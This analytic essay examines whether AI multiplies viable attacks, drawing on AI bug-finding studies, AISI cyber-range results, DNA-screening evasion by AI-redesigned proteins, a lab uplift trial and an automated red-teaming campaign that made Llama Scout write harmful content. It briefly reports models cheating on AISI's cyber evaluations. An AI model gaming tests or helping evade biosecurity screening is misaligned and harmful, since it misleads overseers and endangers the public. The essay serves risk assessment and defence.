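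These numbers probably overstate how many flaws real searchers would find. Simecek and colleagues, who work for or with AISLE, told the models which files to search, and an AI system had already found every flaw in the test. The ten models also used the same prompts and surrounding software, so separately built tools might overlap less in what they find.

AI systems seem to share far fewer findings with people than with each other. Paina, Müller and colleagues (*PROBE*, 2026) collected 2,457 bugs that maintainers of 20 projects had fixed over 18 months, many of them unrelated to security. They then had AI agents search the code from before the fixes. No agent found more than 21% of the bugs, but a panel of AI judges deemed 84% of the agents' other findings real. The agents reported more mistakes in arithmetic and comparisons, while the maintainers more often fixed programs that failed to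 handle some kind of input.

Even among bugs of the same type, separate runs of GPT-5.6 Luna overlapped with each other a median of 6.3 times as much as with the maintainers' fixes. This is a serious problem for capture–recapture, because using two Luna runs as the two teams could give an estimate about a sixth as large as using one Luna run and the maintainers. The maintainers' list is also biased, since people fix the bugs that users notice, but the comparison shows how much the estimate depends on the choice of second searcher.

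Independent searchers overlap less on harder flaws. *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (David and Gervais, May 2026) tested whether three other models could find six flaws linked to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. The flaws were in the operating systems OpenBSD, FreeBSD and Linux and in the video software FFmpeg. Each model got the right file and three attempts at each flaw, for 54 attempts in total.

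GPT-5.5 did best, finding two of the six flaws. It found the FreeBSD flaw in all three attempts and one of the FFmpeg flaws in two attempts. It also found a third flaw once while looking for a different one in the same file. The model that David and Gervais call Claude Opus 4.7 found the FreeBSD flaw once, though the identifier they list for it belongs to the much older Claude Opus 4. Kimi K2 found none.

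The models usually went wrong by settling early on other suspicious code in the file. The FreeBSD flaw was fairly visible because the program copied data into a fixed-size buffer without checking the data's length. Every model missed a flaw in FFmpeg, where a counter could eventually reach a value the program used to mean "empty".

Three attempts are too few to rule out rediscovery. A model with a 10% chance of finding a flaw on each attempt would miss it in all three about 73% of the time, and an attacker can make many more attempts. OpenAI has also released stronger models since. Still, the test makes it doubtful that every flaw one AI system finds is easy for another to find.

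Searchers can therefore report duplicates every day and still miss targets, because many of them find the same easy flaws and few find the hard ones. Capture–recapture then underestimates the total number of flaws, since the easy ones produce most of the overlap and the hard ones rarely appear on either list.

### Fix it before somebody else finds it

Overlap helps a defender who can repair flaws quickly. In the bug-bounty model that Oyama and colleagues build on, researchers and attackers race to find the same severe flaws, so each one that a researcher reports first is one fewer for the attackers. Oyama and colleagues add that rules meant to discourage junk reports can backfire. Requiring a deposit or a working demonstration will drive away some good researchers but won't hinder attackers, who never use the platform.

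The same overlap is dangerous when defenders are slow. Finders and maintainers often agree on an *embargo*, a period of secrecy while they prepare a fix. In the discussion that Kroah-Hartman joined, Jacob Bachmeyer argued that anyone who asks an AI model a similar question should expect a similar answer, so people should treat flaws found with AI as already public. On that view, an embargo mainly keeps users from protecting themselves.

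Suppose other searchers rediscover a third of flaws within 90 days, at a steady rate. A maintainer who fixes each flaw in a week would be too late for about 3% of them, while one who takes 90 days would be too late for 33%. The rate may be higher in the early weeks. In Herr and colleagues' data for Chrome and Android, more than 60% of the rediscoveries in a year came within a month of the first report.

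People who send duplicate reports are trying to help, but attackers don't report what they find, so the number of duplicates understates how many people know about a flaw. If Bagnall's figure of one third applied to the 4,458 flaws that Anthropic had reported and maintainers had not yet patched by November, other people would have reported about 1,500 of them too. The true number could be much lower if many of the flaws are as hard to find as the ones David and Gervais tested.

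Ending embargoes altogether would also make it harder for everyone who ships the affected software to release the fix at the same time. Bagnall thinks this coordination matters more than before because attackers can use AI to turn a patch into an exploit. A short embargo allows for it. How short probably depends on the software, since some programs update themselves and others take engineers months to upgrade.

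When flaws are equally severe, Herr and colleagues suggest first fixing the ones that others are most likely to find. HoF-Bench offers a way to identify them. A maintainer with 100 unpatched flaws could run a few cheap models on the code and start with the flaws that all the models find.

### The same flaws in different attacks

All of this evidence concerns single flaws, but two searchers with the same list of components can still think of different attacks. At the payroll firm, both might know about the leaked staff password and the password saved in a file, but only one might realise that the first leads to the second.

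Two red teams are also likely to overlap less in the combinations they find than in the individual flaws, because finding a combination requires finding every flaw in it. In the capture–recapture example, the second team found 20% of the first team's flaws. If the first team's best attack needs three of its flaws, and the second team has an independent 20% chance of finding each, it will find all three only 0.8% of the time.

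That matters less to a defender who repairs components. The second team has about a 49% chance of finding at least one of the three flaws, and fixing any one of them breaks the attack. But the firm still has to make the repair, and may delay it if the flaw looks harmless on its own.

None of these studies measured how often independent searchers find the same combinations of flaws. To measure that, two red teams would have to attack the same network separately and compare their full routes.

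## Does AI join known techniques into working attacks?

An AI system could help an attacker in three ways. It could find a new component, such as the flaw in the payroll firm's website. It could chain known components by working out that the leaked staff password opens the remote-login page and that the database password sits in a file behind it. Or it could invent a new kind of attack. "Spectre Attacks" (2018) introduced one by showing that a technique for making processors faster also lets programs read each other's secrets.

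The growth models mostly concern chaining, which means joining known techniques into a working attack. Chaining adds nothing to the firm's 20 components, but it turns a possible combination into one that a thief can use. Public records list flaws one at a time, so they contain little evidence of chaining, and the best evidence comes from tests.

Irregular, a company that measures how well AI models can hack, has one set of challenges for finding unknown flaws in real software and hardware and another for carrying out a whole attack, from planning to completion. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that this OpenAI model solved 39% of the hard flaw-finding challenges, compared with 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and that neither solved any in the top tier. On the whole-attack challenges, average success rose from 27% for Sol to 59% for Astra.

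GPT-6 Astra also solved 20 of 22 single tasks at least once. The gap between that and 59% suggests that joining steps is itself difficult. Part of the gap comes from the scoring, though, because a single task counts as solved after one success in several attempts, while the 59% is an average.

### Thirty-two steps in order

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on *cyber ranges*, simulated networks that a model has to attack without human help. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a company with about 20 machines on four sub-networks. The model has to copy protected data from an internal database, which is also what the payroll thief wants. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the 32 steps this takes, including exploring the network, exploiting flaws, stealing credentials and moving from machine to machine. AISI estimates that a human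 expert would need about 20 hours.

Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. It completed an average of 22 steps. The later results below are from AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* and *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

| Reported in 2026 | Range | Model | Runs completed |
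|---|---|---|---|
| April | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| May | The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| May | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| May | Cooling Tower (industrial equipment) | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

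Finishing a range is evidence that a model can chain techniques, because later steps depend on earlier ones. A model may be able to steal a password and log in to a database, but it will still fail if it doesn't try the stolen password on the database.

A long chain also requires high reliability at each step. Suppose all 32 steps are equally hard and independent, and the model gets one try at each. A model that succeeds at 90% of steps then completes only about 3% of its runs. Completing 30% of runs takes a success rate of about 96.3% per step, and completing 60% takes about 98.4%. A small improvement at single steps can therefore look like a sudden new ability to carry out whole attacks. Real models can retry, so they may reach the same completion rates with lower success rates per attempt.

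The April and May results don't show that a model can discover a chain nobody knew about, because AISI's experts had placed the vulnerabilities to form a known chain. A working combination was therefore certain to exist, whereas an attacker at the payroll firm can't be sure there is one.

### A network without a planted route

Zero Energy is better evidence on this point. AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps to imitate a company doing sensitive commercial research, and followed many standard defensive practices. Nobody deliberately left a way in, so the models had to find both the parts of an attack and the order in which to use them.

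*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Twelve successes in twelve runs are compatible with a true success rate as low as 78%, which would still be far above what any model achieved on The Last Ones in May.

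AISI lists several limits on what its results imply for real companies, including that it switched off the safeguards that normally make the models refuse to help with hacking. A member of the public would therefore not get the same help. That protection may not last long. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the best downloadable models trailed the leading closed ones by four to seven months. If that gap holds, a downloadable model as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra would appear between about March and June 2027, though AISI doesn't know whether it will hold. The best downloadable model in July, GLM-5.2, stalled partway through The Last Ones, in runs that cost about $46 each.

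Zero Energy had automated security controls, but nobody was watching for intruders. Half of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs took longer than 15.4 hours, so a security team that noticed each attack at the start and ended it within that time would have stopped about half of them.

The third condition resulted from a setup error that gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI intended, though no login credentials. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that the models effectively began as an attacker who already had a foothold. The Last Ones also starts after the initial break-in, so none of these results covers a complete attack from outside. If the break-in works one time in ten, an attacker who always succeeds afterwards has a 10% chance overall.

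AISI plans to test the two starting points separately. It considers the December results a lower bound on what the models can do, partly because GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time or different instructions.

In a July post, AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A model that reaches the goal through a loophole in the test may have skipped the chain, so someone has to read the record of a run before counting it as chaining.

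AISI reports that both Astra models carried out "original and experimental security research", forming hypotheses, testing them and building their own tools. It had not seen this in its ranges before. This goes beyond combining known techniques, but a tool written for one network has a far narrower reach than something like Spectre, which affected processors worldwide.

### Chains outside the laboratory

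Real attacks provide much weaker evidence that AI chains techniques together. The criminal exploit that Google reported in May 2026 let an attacker bypass two-factor authentication, the second proof of identity at login, in a popular tool for managing computers over the web. SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) reports that the code contained an invented severity score and long teaching notes of the kind that AI models tend to write. Google was highly confident that a model had helped find the flaw and turn it into an exploit.

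The criminals planned to use it against many targets, but their own errors probably hindered them. The software's maker has since issued a patch.

This new component is useful only in combination, because an attacker who can skip the second proof of identity normally still needs the password. If the payroll firm had protected its remote login with a second check that had this flaw, attackers could still have got in with the leaked staff password. But pairing a bypass with stolen passwords is an obvious idea, and nothing in Google's account suggests that the idea came from AI.

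Google also described a group linked to China that used AI agents to probe a Japanese technology company. The agents switched between existing reconnaissance tools with little human supervision, which is a form of chaining, though only in the first stage of an attack.

People were already building longer chains without any reported help from AI. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on Android phones that joined three flaws, in the Chrome browser, a graphics library and a graphics driver. The flaws' identifiers date from 2024, 2025 and 2023, so a newer flaw may have made the older ones useful again.

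In another 2025 case, criminals broke into companies through Oracle's E-Business Suite, a package of business software, weeks before a patch was available. They used one or both of two flaws. Even Google's account doesn't establish whether this was a chain, which shows how hard it is to count chains from investigations. Charrier and colleagues don't mention AI in describing either attack, and they expect AI to speed up exploit development in 2026.

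In late 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a marked rise in AI-driven attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers were using programs that let AI agents run existing hacking tools. The agency wrote that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel". It said the agents search quickly, exhaustively and at low cost, but are still easy to detect because they make so much noise.

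The NCSC's observation doesn't rule out inventive chaining, since old weaknesses can still be combined in new ways, but most of the observed attacks seem to have needed little of it. Similarly, Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that when models from four companies reached real systems during security tests in the summer of 2026, most got in by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials.

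AI can also make an attack chain viable by making one step cheaper, even if a person combines all the steps. Irregular's *Offense at Scale* argues that the progress that matters is on steps that used to need a rare specialist. Suppose an attack has four easy steps at $1,000 each and one hard step at $96,000, for a total of $100,000. If AI cuts the hard step to $1,000, the attack costs $5,000 and becomes worthwhile for a thief who hopes to make $20,000.

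### One component in many places

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* names no algorithms, and the companies are withholding their methods. The NCSC confirmed that the discovery is new and valid and that it concerns algorithms in current use, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026).

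A weakness of this kind could be used in far more combinations than an ordinary flaw, because so many systems use the same algorithms. Suppose, for illustration, that someone could easily forge a common type of digital signature, a code that proves who sent something and that nobody has changed it. The payroll firm might rely on such signatures for remote login, software updates and the payment files it sends to the bank. The thief could then use a forged login instead of the leaked staff password, or a forged update instead of the website flaw to take over the web server. A forged payment file could let the thief take money without touching the database.

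One component would then make three new attacks possible at this firm, and 30,000 across 10,000 firms with the same arrangements. The meeting-room display, also one component, did not make any new attacks possible.

The companies see no immediate threat to the public and say the weaknesses do not affect the newer US post-quantum standards, which are designed to withstand future quantum computers. The Financial Times reported that the findings do not break RSA-2048, a standard that online finance uses.

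A real mathematical weakness in a code can still be useless to a thief. If a code takes 2¹²⁸ operations to break, a computer that performs a billion billion operations a second would need about 11 trillion years. A discovery that reduces the work to 2¹⁰⁰ operations would make the code 268 million times weaker, but breaking it would still take some 40,000 years, so no new attack would be viable. A further reduction to 2⁷⁰ would bring the time down to 20 minutes, and every combination of techniques that lacked only this component would become viable at about the same time.

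Replacing the weak algorithm would remove all these attacks at once, but the replacement has to reach every system. Anthropic and OpenAI have brought forward their own switch to the post-quantum standards, but only to the first half of 2027, and a ten-year-old factory controller may never receive the new algorithm. The new algorithm also wouldn't protect encrypted messages that somebody copied before the switch.

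The announcement is therefore strong evidence that AI can find important new components. The methods may also be a new kind of attack if they work on many algorithms, but outsiders can't judge that while the companies keep them secret. The announcement includes no example of a chain that uses the weaknesses.

### Counting chains and judging their novelty

Nobody has published a count of distinct viable chains over time, which is the number most needed to assess the argument about recombination. AISI's 23 completed runs on Zero Energy don't provide that count, because the total would be the same whether the models found 23 different routes or the same route 23 times.

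Counts of flaws used in real attacks are also hard to interpret, because one attack can use several flaws. Google tracked 15 zero-days in phone systems in 2025, up from nine in 2024. Charrier and colleagues attribute the rise partly to chains of three or more flaws, and partly to researchers recovering whole chains where they used to find only fragments. The 15 flaws could come from five attacks that used three each, and the nine from nine separate attacks. So the count can rise because phones have become harder to attack and each attack needs more flaws.

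A repeated experiment would work better. Researchers could build a copy of a typical company network and let an AI system attack it 100 times, which would cost roughly $17,000 at GPT-6.2 Astra's median price. For each successful route, they would remove one component at a time and replay the attack to find which components it needed. They would then count the different sets of needed components.

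The results would also hint at how many routes remain. Suppose that out of 100 runs, 60 use one route, 30 use another, and the other ten each use a route that no other run found. By the standard Good–Turing estimate, the chance that the next run finds a new route is about 10/100, or 10%. As with capture–recapture, the estimate leaves out any routes that the AI system can't find.

Every six months, the researchers could run the old AI system on a version of the network with that period's new software and settings, to isolate the effect of new components. They could also run the newest AI system on the original network, to isolate the effect of better searching. If routes multiplied much faster than components in the first test, that would be direct evidence of a combinatorial attack surface.

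The other missing measurement is whether AI produces more original attack chains than people do. Human red teams and AI systems could attack the same unpublished network with equal budgets and record every step in a common format. Judges who didn't know which chains came from AI would compare them with published accounts of earlier attacks.

Teng's method of sorting drugs could also be used to sort attack routes. A route would count as novel if it has a component that no earlier account contains, as a recombination if it joins known components for the first time, and as reuse otherwise. If 30% of the AI's successful routes were recombinations and only 10% of the human teams' were, that would suggest AI explores combinations that people overlook.

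Published accounts are incomplete, so both groups would look more original than they are, but the error should affect them about equally. A truly new kind of attack would be harder to score because it might not fit the common format, and the judges would have to recognise it without an existing category.

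## Does the argument hold for biology and chemistry?

If a thief copies the payroll firm's database, the firm can delete the saved password the next morning, and the maker of its website software can send every other customer a patch. But nobody can send a similar fix to people who have already breathed in a poison or caught a new disease.

A defence that would be excellent for software may therefore be far too weak here. Suppose 100 groups each try an attack once, each with a 1% chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. If the groups are trying to start a pandemic, there will probably be one, whereas the same success rate in attacks on firms would probably mean that one or two firms lose their data.

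In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Nick Bostrom compares two imaginary weapons, each of which five semi-skilled people could make in a year. If the weapon is one small nuclear device, most cities would probably survive. If it is a disease that could kill billions after a single release, Bostrom expects civilisation to be destroyed within a few years. Chemical weapons are closer to the nuclear case, because a poison doesn't copy itself.

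In the second case, how fast viable combinations multiply matters less than whether there is even one that such a group could manage.

### Drawing inventions from an urn

Bostrom pictures invention as drawing balls from a large urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) and some have been grey (harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and people can't un-invent a technology. The *vulnerable world hypothesis* is that the urn contains at least one black ball, so that continued invention will almost certainly bring devastation unless policing or global governance becomes far stronger. Bostrom considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true.

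If each draw had a one in 10,000 chance of being black, 5,000 draws would give about a 39% chance of at least one black ball. But this assumes the draws are random and independent, and critics have questioned both assumptions.

The astronomer Milan Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, objects that new technologies don't appear at random. They grow out of existing ones in steps that engineers can explain, so people could map the possible technologies in advance and avoid the dangerous ones. This is mapping in much the same sense as a red team's, but a good map would also help anyone looking for a dangerous technology. Bostrom's own example illustrates the problem. In his fictional history, the physicist Leo Szilard discovers an easy way to make a nuclear bomb and can't persuade colleagues to keep quiet about it without telling them what it is.

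*Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* points out that the policy lessons depend on how one interprets Bostrom's urn of inventions, including whether the draws are independent. If inventions are combinations of earlier ones, each ball drawn adds new balls to the urn, some of which may be protective. Bostrom accepts that a vulnerability can close once protection becomes affordable, so the order in which inventions arrive matters a lot.

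People often say that small groups are becoming able to do more damage, but the economist Robin Hanson writes in the Overcoming Bias post *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* that he has seen no data series that shows it. The post also quotes Anders Sandberg, who looked at the lethality of weapons over time and found no strong trend in the damage small actors can do. This is decent evidence against a gradual worsening but weaker evidence against a sudden one, because a catastrophic technology could be discovered without any earlier trend.

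### 40,000 molecules in six hours

The best-known example of AI searching for dangerous combinations is more than four years old. Researchers at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a company that uses AI to look for new drugs, were preparing a conference talk on *dual use*, the potential of helpful research to do harm. They inverted a drug-discovery model so that it looked for toxic molecules, and it proposed about 40,000 in under six hours, according to Tech Brew's *Drug-discovery AI can be inverted to create chemical weapons, scientists find* (2022).

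*Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (Urbina, Lentzos and Invernizzi, 2022) reported the result. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022) describes it as a thought experiment that became a "computational proof". The work showed that a model can propose such molecules quickly. The list included several known chemical weapons, but the researchers didn't make or test any of the 40,000 molecules.

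The new molecules are therefore only possible combinations, and the study can't show how many are viable. A candidate is viable only if it acts as the model predicted and an attacker can make it from obtainable materials, handle it and use it. If one new candidate in 1,000 met these conditions, the list would contain about 40 new weapons, but if one in a million did, it would probably contain none.

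Finding out which candidates are viable is slow. A chemist who could make and test one a week would need about 770 years to get through them all. This is the processing limit Weitzman described, and the drug firms Teng studied also had far more untried combinations than they could use. A better model could shorten the list, but somebody would still have to make and test the candidates left on it.

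von Csefalvay (2022), in *A different shade of grey*, called the whole worry unreasonable, remarking that the world already has enough chemical weapons. This is a fair point about an attacker who simply wants something that works, since a known weapon is a safer bet than an untested prediction. It has less force where the defence consists of a list of known threats, because a new molecule won't be on it.

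### Rewriting a protein

Biology has a defence of this kind, and researchers have tested it. DNA carries the instructions for making proteins, which are chains of small units called amino acids. Laboratories often order DNA from specialised companies, which use software to compare each order with a list of known *sequences of concern*, such as the genes for toxins. A close match leads to a review.

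*Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025) examined whether AI could rewrite a harmful protein so that screening software no longer recognised it. Working entirely on computers, the researchers used openly available AI tools to produce versions with different sequences that should still fold into nearly the same shape. They generated roughly 76,000 designs from 72 harmful proteins, according to Science News' *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards*.

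In *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues report that screening tools flagged nearly all the original proteins but missed thousands of the redesigned ones, though not every tool did badly. The researchers then worked with the tools' makers on an update, after which the tools caught an average of 97% of the designs that seemed most likely to work.

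The 97% applies only to designs that scored as more likely to keep their function on computer measures, which may be wrong in either direction. The remaining 3% therefore doesn't mean that about 2,300 working toxins (3% of 76,000 designs) can get past the software.

In *Experimental Evaluation of AI-Driven Protein Design Risks Using Safe Biological Proxies*, Ikonomova, Wittmann and colleagues (2025) later made redesigned versions of harmless proteins and tested whether they still worked. The results suggest that predictions based on shape are often too generous, because a design could have the right predicted shape and still do nothing. The researchers concluded that current tools can't reliably rewrite a given protein so that it both keeps working and evades screening. But an unreliable tool can still succeed occasionally, and harmful proteins may not behave exactly like the harmless stand-ins.

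The same team has since tested whether the updated software recognises redesigned proteins from short pieces of their DNA (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026, *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*). Two of the four tools did so robustly without further changes. Of the other two, one missed too many dangerous pieces and one flagged too many harmless ones, but newer versions of both did better.

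This result is reassuring about pieces, but it doesn't apply to the missing 3%, because the test included only redesigned proteins that at least three of the four screening tools had already caught when screening them whole. All the screening tools did worse as the designs became less like anything in nature. Current AI design tools seem largely unable to produce working proteins that different, but Wittmann and colleagues expect this kind of screening to become less effective as the design tools improve.

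### Why a longer list won't do

The screeners could not add every variant to the list. *Beyond sequence similarity* (Abel, Alexanian and colleagues, 2026) gives figures that show why. Fewer than one protein sequence in 100 billion may be able to do even a simple job, such as binding to a particular molecule. But a protein 75 units long has about 4 × 10⁹⁷ possible sequences. At one in 100 billion, about 4 × 10⁸⁶ of them would do the job, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Even if working sequences were a million times rarer, no list could hold them.

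Most of these will never occur to anybody, and a designer picking at random would need about 100 billion tries for each success. AI can do better than random picking because working proteins follow patterns. For example, they have to fold stably, and their functional parts have to sit in the right places. A model that learns these patterns can find working sequences very different from any natural one.

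A screener can use the same patterns. Abel and colleagues propose screening by predicted function, which means checking what a protein would do as well as what it resembles. The software would only have to answer a narrow question, such as whether a protein can be confidently ruled out as a certain type of toxin, rather than work out everything the protein does. If it can't be ruled out, a person reviews the order. Abel and colleagues would start with well-understood toxins and then move on to more complicated functions.

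Screening by predicted function is a bit like Google's use of Rust to prevent a whole class of flaw, except that a prediction can be wrong. It also still needs a list of harmful functions, though that list is far shorter than a list of sequences. *Synthetic nucleic acids in a post-agent biosecurity Era* warns that people could in theory build harmful things without using any sequence from a known pathogen, so somebody has to think of a function before it can go on the list.

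False alarms are a more immediate obstacle. Suppose a company runs 50 specialised models, each of which wrongly flags 1% of harmless orders. If their mistakes are independent, about 40% of harmless orders will need a review. Since almost all orders are harmless, reviewers would spend almost all their time on false alarms. Some tools already include some function prediction, but according to Wittmann and colleagues' 2026 paper, no system built mainly around it is ready for everyday use.

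### Materials, skill, testing and time

Unlike a thief attacking the payroll firm, who needs only a computer, a person with a design for something harmful still has to get materials and equipment, do the laboratory work, test whether the product works, and avoid notice for the weeks or months this takes.

DNA orders are a useful place to intervene because the company learns both what is being ordered and who is ordering it, as IFP's *How to secure the DNA supply chain* explains. By its count, fewer than 50 people worldwide work full-time on securing the DNA supply chain. These limits apply mainly to individuals and small groups. A government can supply its own materials and experts, so other countries have to deter it instead, according to the policy analysis described in ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026).

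AI can't supply materials, but it might replace some of the skill. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public test of this, a randomised trial in which 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks in a fully equipped lab to complete a series of tasks that stand in for making a virus. About half could use the leading AI models of mid-2025, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions. The rest had only the internet.

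Four of the 77 people with AI finished the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). These numbers are so small that they are compatible with AI cutting the chance of finishing by three quarters or more than doubling it. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, more people completed the step with AI than without it. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any AI model.

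Some participants failed because they used the wrong pieces of DNA, according to *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), which re-examined their notebooks and chat records. Another reading is that laboratory work takes *tacit knowledge*, the know-how that people get only through practice, and that a chatbot can't pass it on. In one task, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a set before joining them in the lab. The original analysis suggested that 56 people in the AI group had chosen correctly and that only 12 of them (21%) then succeeded. But many had requested several pieces, including the right ones, and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had used both the right pieces and a suitable method, so the success rate for the hands-on part may have been as high as 41%.

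The AI models had often given bad advice at a step that requires no manual skill. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes.

If better advice had led all 60 people who requested materials to use the right pieces and method, and 41% of them had succeeded, about 25 would have succeeded instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, since the people who chose well may also have been more careful in the lab. Even if success at this task doubled and everything else stayed the same, completion of the core tasks would rise only from about 5% to about 10%.

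### Are these limits weakening?

The case that they are weakening rests partly on that reanalysis. In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) add that the simplest forms of biological misuse require only basic laboratory skills, so inexperience is an unreliable safeguard. They base this on their own and their colleagues' years in the lab, not on an experiment.

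Machines may also take over some of the manual lab work. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, describes AutoDNA, a laboratory in Shanghai where AI agents turn plain-language requests into DNA experiments and run the equipment. Some developers withhold details of biological AI tools to prevent misuse, but this offers less protection if coding agents can rebuild the tools from published information. AISI's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) introduces a test of whether they can.

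The same examples also support the opposite case. People built AutoDNA, prepared its chemicals, restocked it and fixed it when equipment failed. It didn't work with cells or animals, and Turner notes that the study does not show that a novice could use it for anything dangerous. The participants in the trial had a safe, legal, well-stocked laboratory, and about 95% of them still didn't finish. An attacker would have to obtain the same resources without attracting attention. The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) confirms that only laboratory work can show whether a designed protein or molecule functions.

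According to Science News, James Diggans of the DNA manufacturer Twist Bioscience told reporters that "close to zero" people have tried to order harmful proteins. That is encouraging, but a company can count only the attempts it recognises. Bostrom points out that the terrorist groups Aum Shinrikyo and Al-Qaeda both sought biological weapons.

Both cases can be partly right. Suppose an attack needs five hard steps, and a small group has a 20% chance of completing each. The whole attack then succeeds about 0.03% of the time. If AI doubles the chance at only the two steps done at a computer, the total rises fourfold, to about 0.13%. If it doubles the chance at all five, the total rises 32-fold, to about 1%. The evidence from 2026 shows clear progress on the computer steps and much less on the physical ones, so further gains on the physical steps could greatly raise the total.

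### Repair, failure and defences without a list

Repair is slower in biology than in software, even when the flaw is in software used for biosecurity. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, one of Wittmann's co-authors, says experts called the screening gap the first "zero day" for AI and biosecurity, and that a two-year joint effort followed. Chrome's developers typically fixed AI-found flaws within a month. The biosecurity teams installed updates during those two years, but they had to be careful about what they disclosed. Biologists often can't publish their map of the attack surface at all, whereas software defenders can publish a flaw together with its patch. Wittmann and colleagues still withhold the supplementary data from their 2026 study because it could help an attacker.

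A vaccine is the closest equivalent to a software patch for a new disease. The first COVID-19 vaccines reached the public about 11 months after scientists published the virus's genome, which was exceptionally fast. If cases double every three days, a month's delay multiplies them by about 1,000.

Failed attempts set a biological attacker back much more than a cyberattacker. An AI agent can try thousands of passwords overnight, whereas a failed experiment can waste weeks and scarce materials, and may injure the person doing it. Failures can also give the attacker away. If an attacker placed ten dangerous orders, even a screen that caught only half of such orders would have a 99.9% chance of flagging at least one, assuming its mistakes were independent, but this would help only if somebody followed up the flag.

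Some defences work without a list of threats. Filters and better ventilation remove airborne germs whether or not anyone has identified them, and redesigning a protein to evade screening does not help an attacker get past a filter. Suppose each infected person would normally infect three others, and three independent measures each prevent a third of infections. Each person then infects 3 × (2/3)³, or about 0.9 others, and the outbreak shrinks. But the measures have to be in most of the places where people meet, and they do little against a disease that spreads through food or touch.

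Broad early detection also works without a list of known threats. Health agencies can regularly sequence the genetic material in sewage and look for any sequence that keeps getting more common, even an unfamiliar one. If cases double every three days, finding an outbreak two weeks earlier means the response starts when there are about 1/25 as many infections.

Defenders then have to be ready to respond. *Resilient Biosecurity in the Era of AI-Enabled Bioweapons* (2025) argues for putting more effort into rapid laboratory testing and factories that can switch quickly to new products, because predictive filters are unreliable even for known threats. AI can also help them respond. *Protein design, generative AI and biological security* describes designed proteins that capture germs for detection tests, and others that bind to viruses and might become treatments.

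These defences work less well against chemical attacks. A poison doesn't spread from person to person, so there is no growing outbreak to detect early, and a filter that traps germs may let a gas through. Defenders have to rely more on controlling materials and treating victims quickly, but the amount of poison the attacker can make limits the harm from any one attack.

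## How should the coverage of red teaming be judged?

A red team usually reports how many attacks it tried and how many worked. Those numbers aren't enough to calculate coverage, which is the share of possible attacks that the team tried. If the payroll firm's red team tries 5,000 attacks, they may include nearly everything a thief would do or only repeat one idea.

### 674 attacks in three hours

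AI makes it easy to produce large attack counts. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers, 2026) describes a campaign against Meta's Llama Scout model. An operator stated the aims in plain language, and an AI agent chose the attacks, ran them and scored the answers. In about three hours, the agent ran 674 attacks for 68 goals, such as getting the model to write a phishing email. One attack could take many trials, and the agent ran 7,727 trials in all.

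The reported success rate was 85%, which matches 573 "findings" divided by 674 attacks. But the same results list 401 full successes (59.5%), 20 partial ones and 253 refusals. Full and partial successes total only 421, so at least 152 of the findings must come from attacks the model refused. The system rated exactly 152 findings as low severity, and these are probably the refusals.

The campaign establishes that people can quickly get Llama Scout to produce harmful answers without writing any code. A single confirmed success would be enough to show that the model can fail, but confirmation matters because one AI model, Kimi K2, both wrote the attacks and judged the results. Dheekonda and colleagues, whose company Dreadnode makes the testing system, acknowledge that automated judges make mistakes and let people overrule them.

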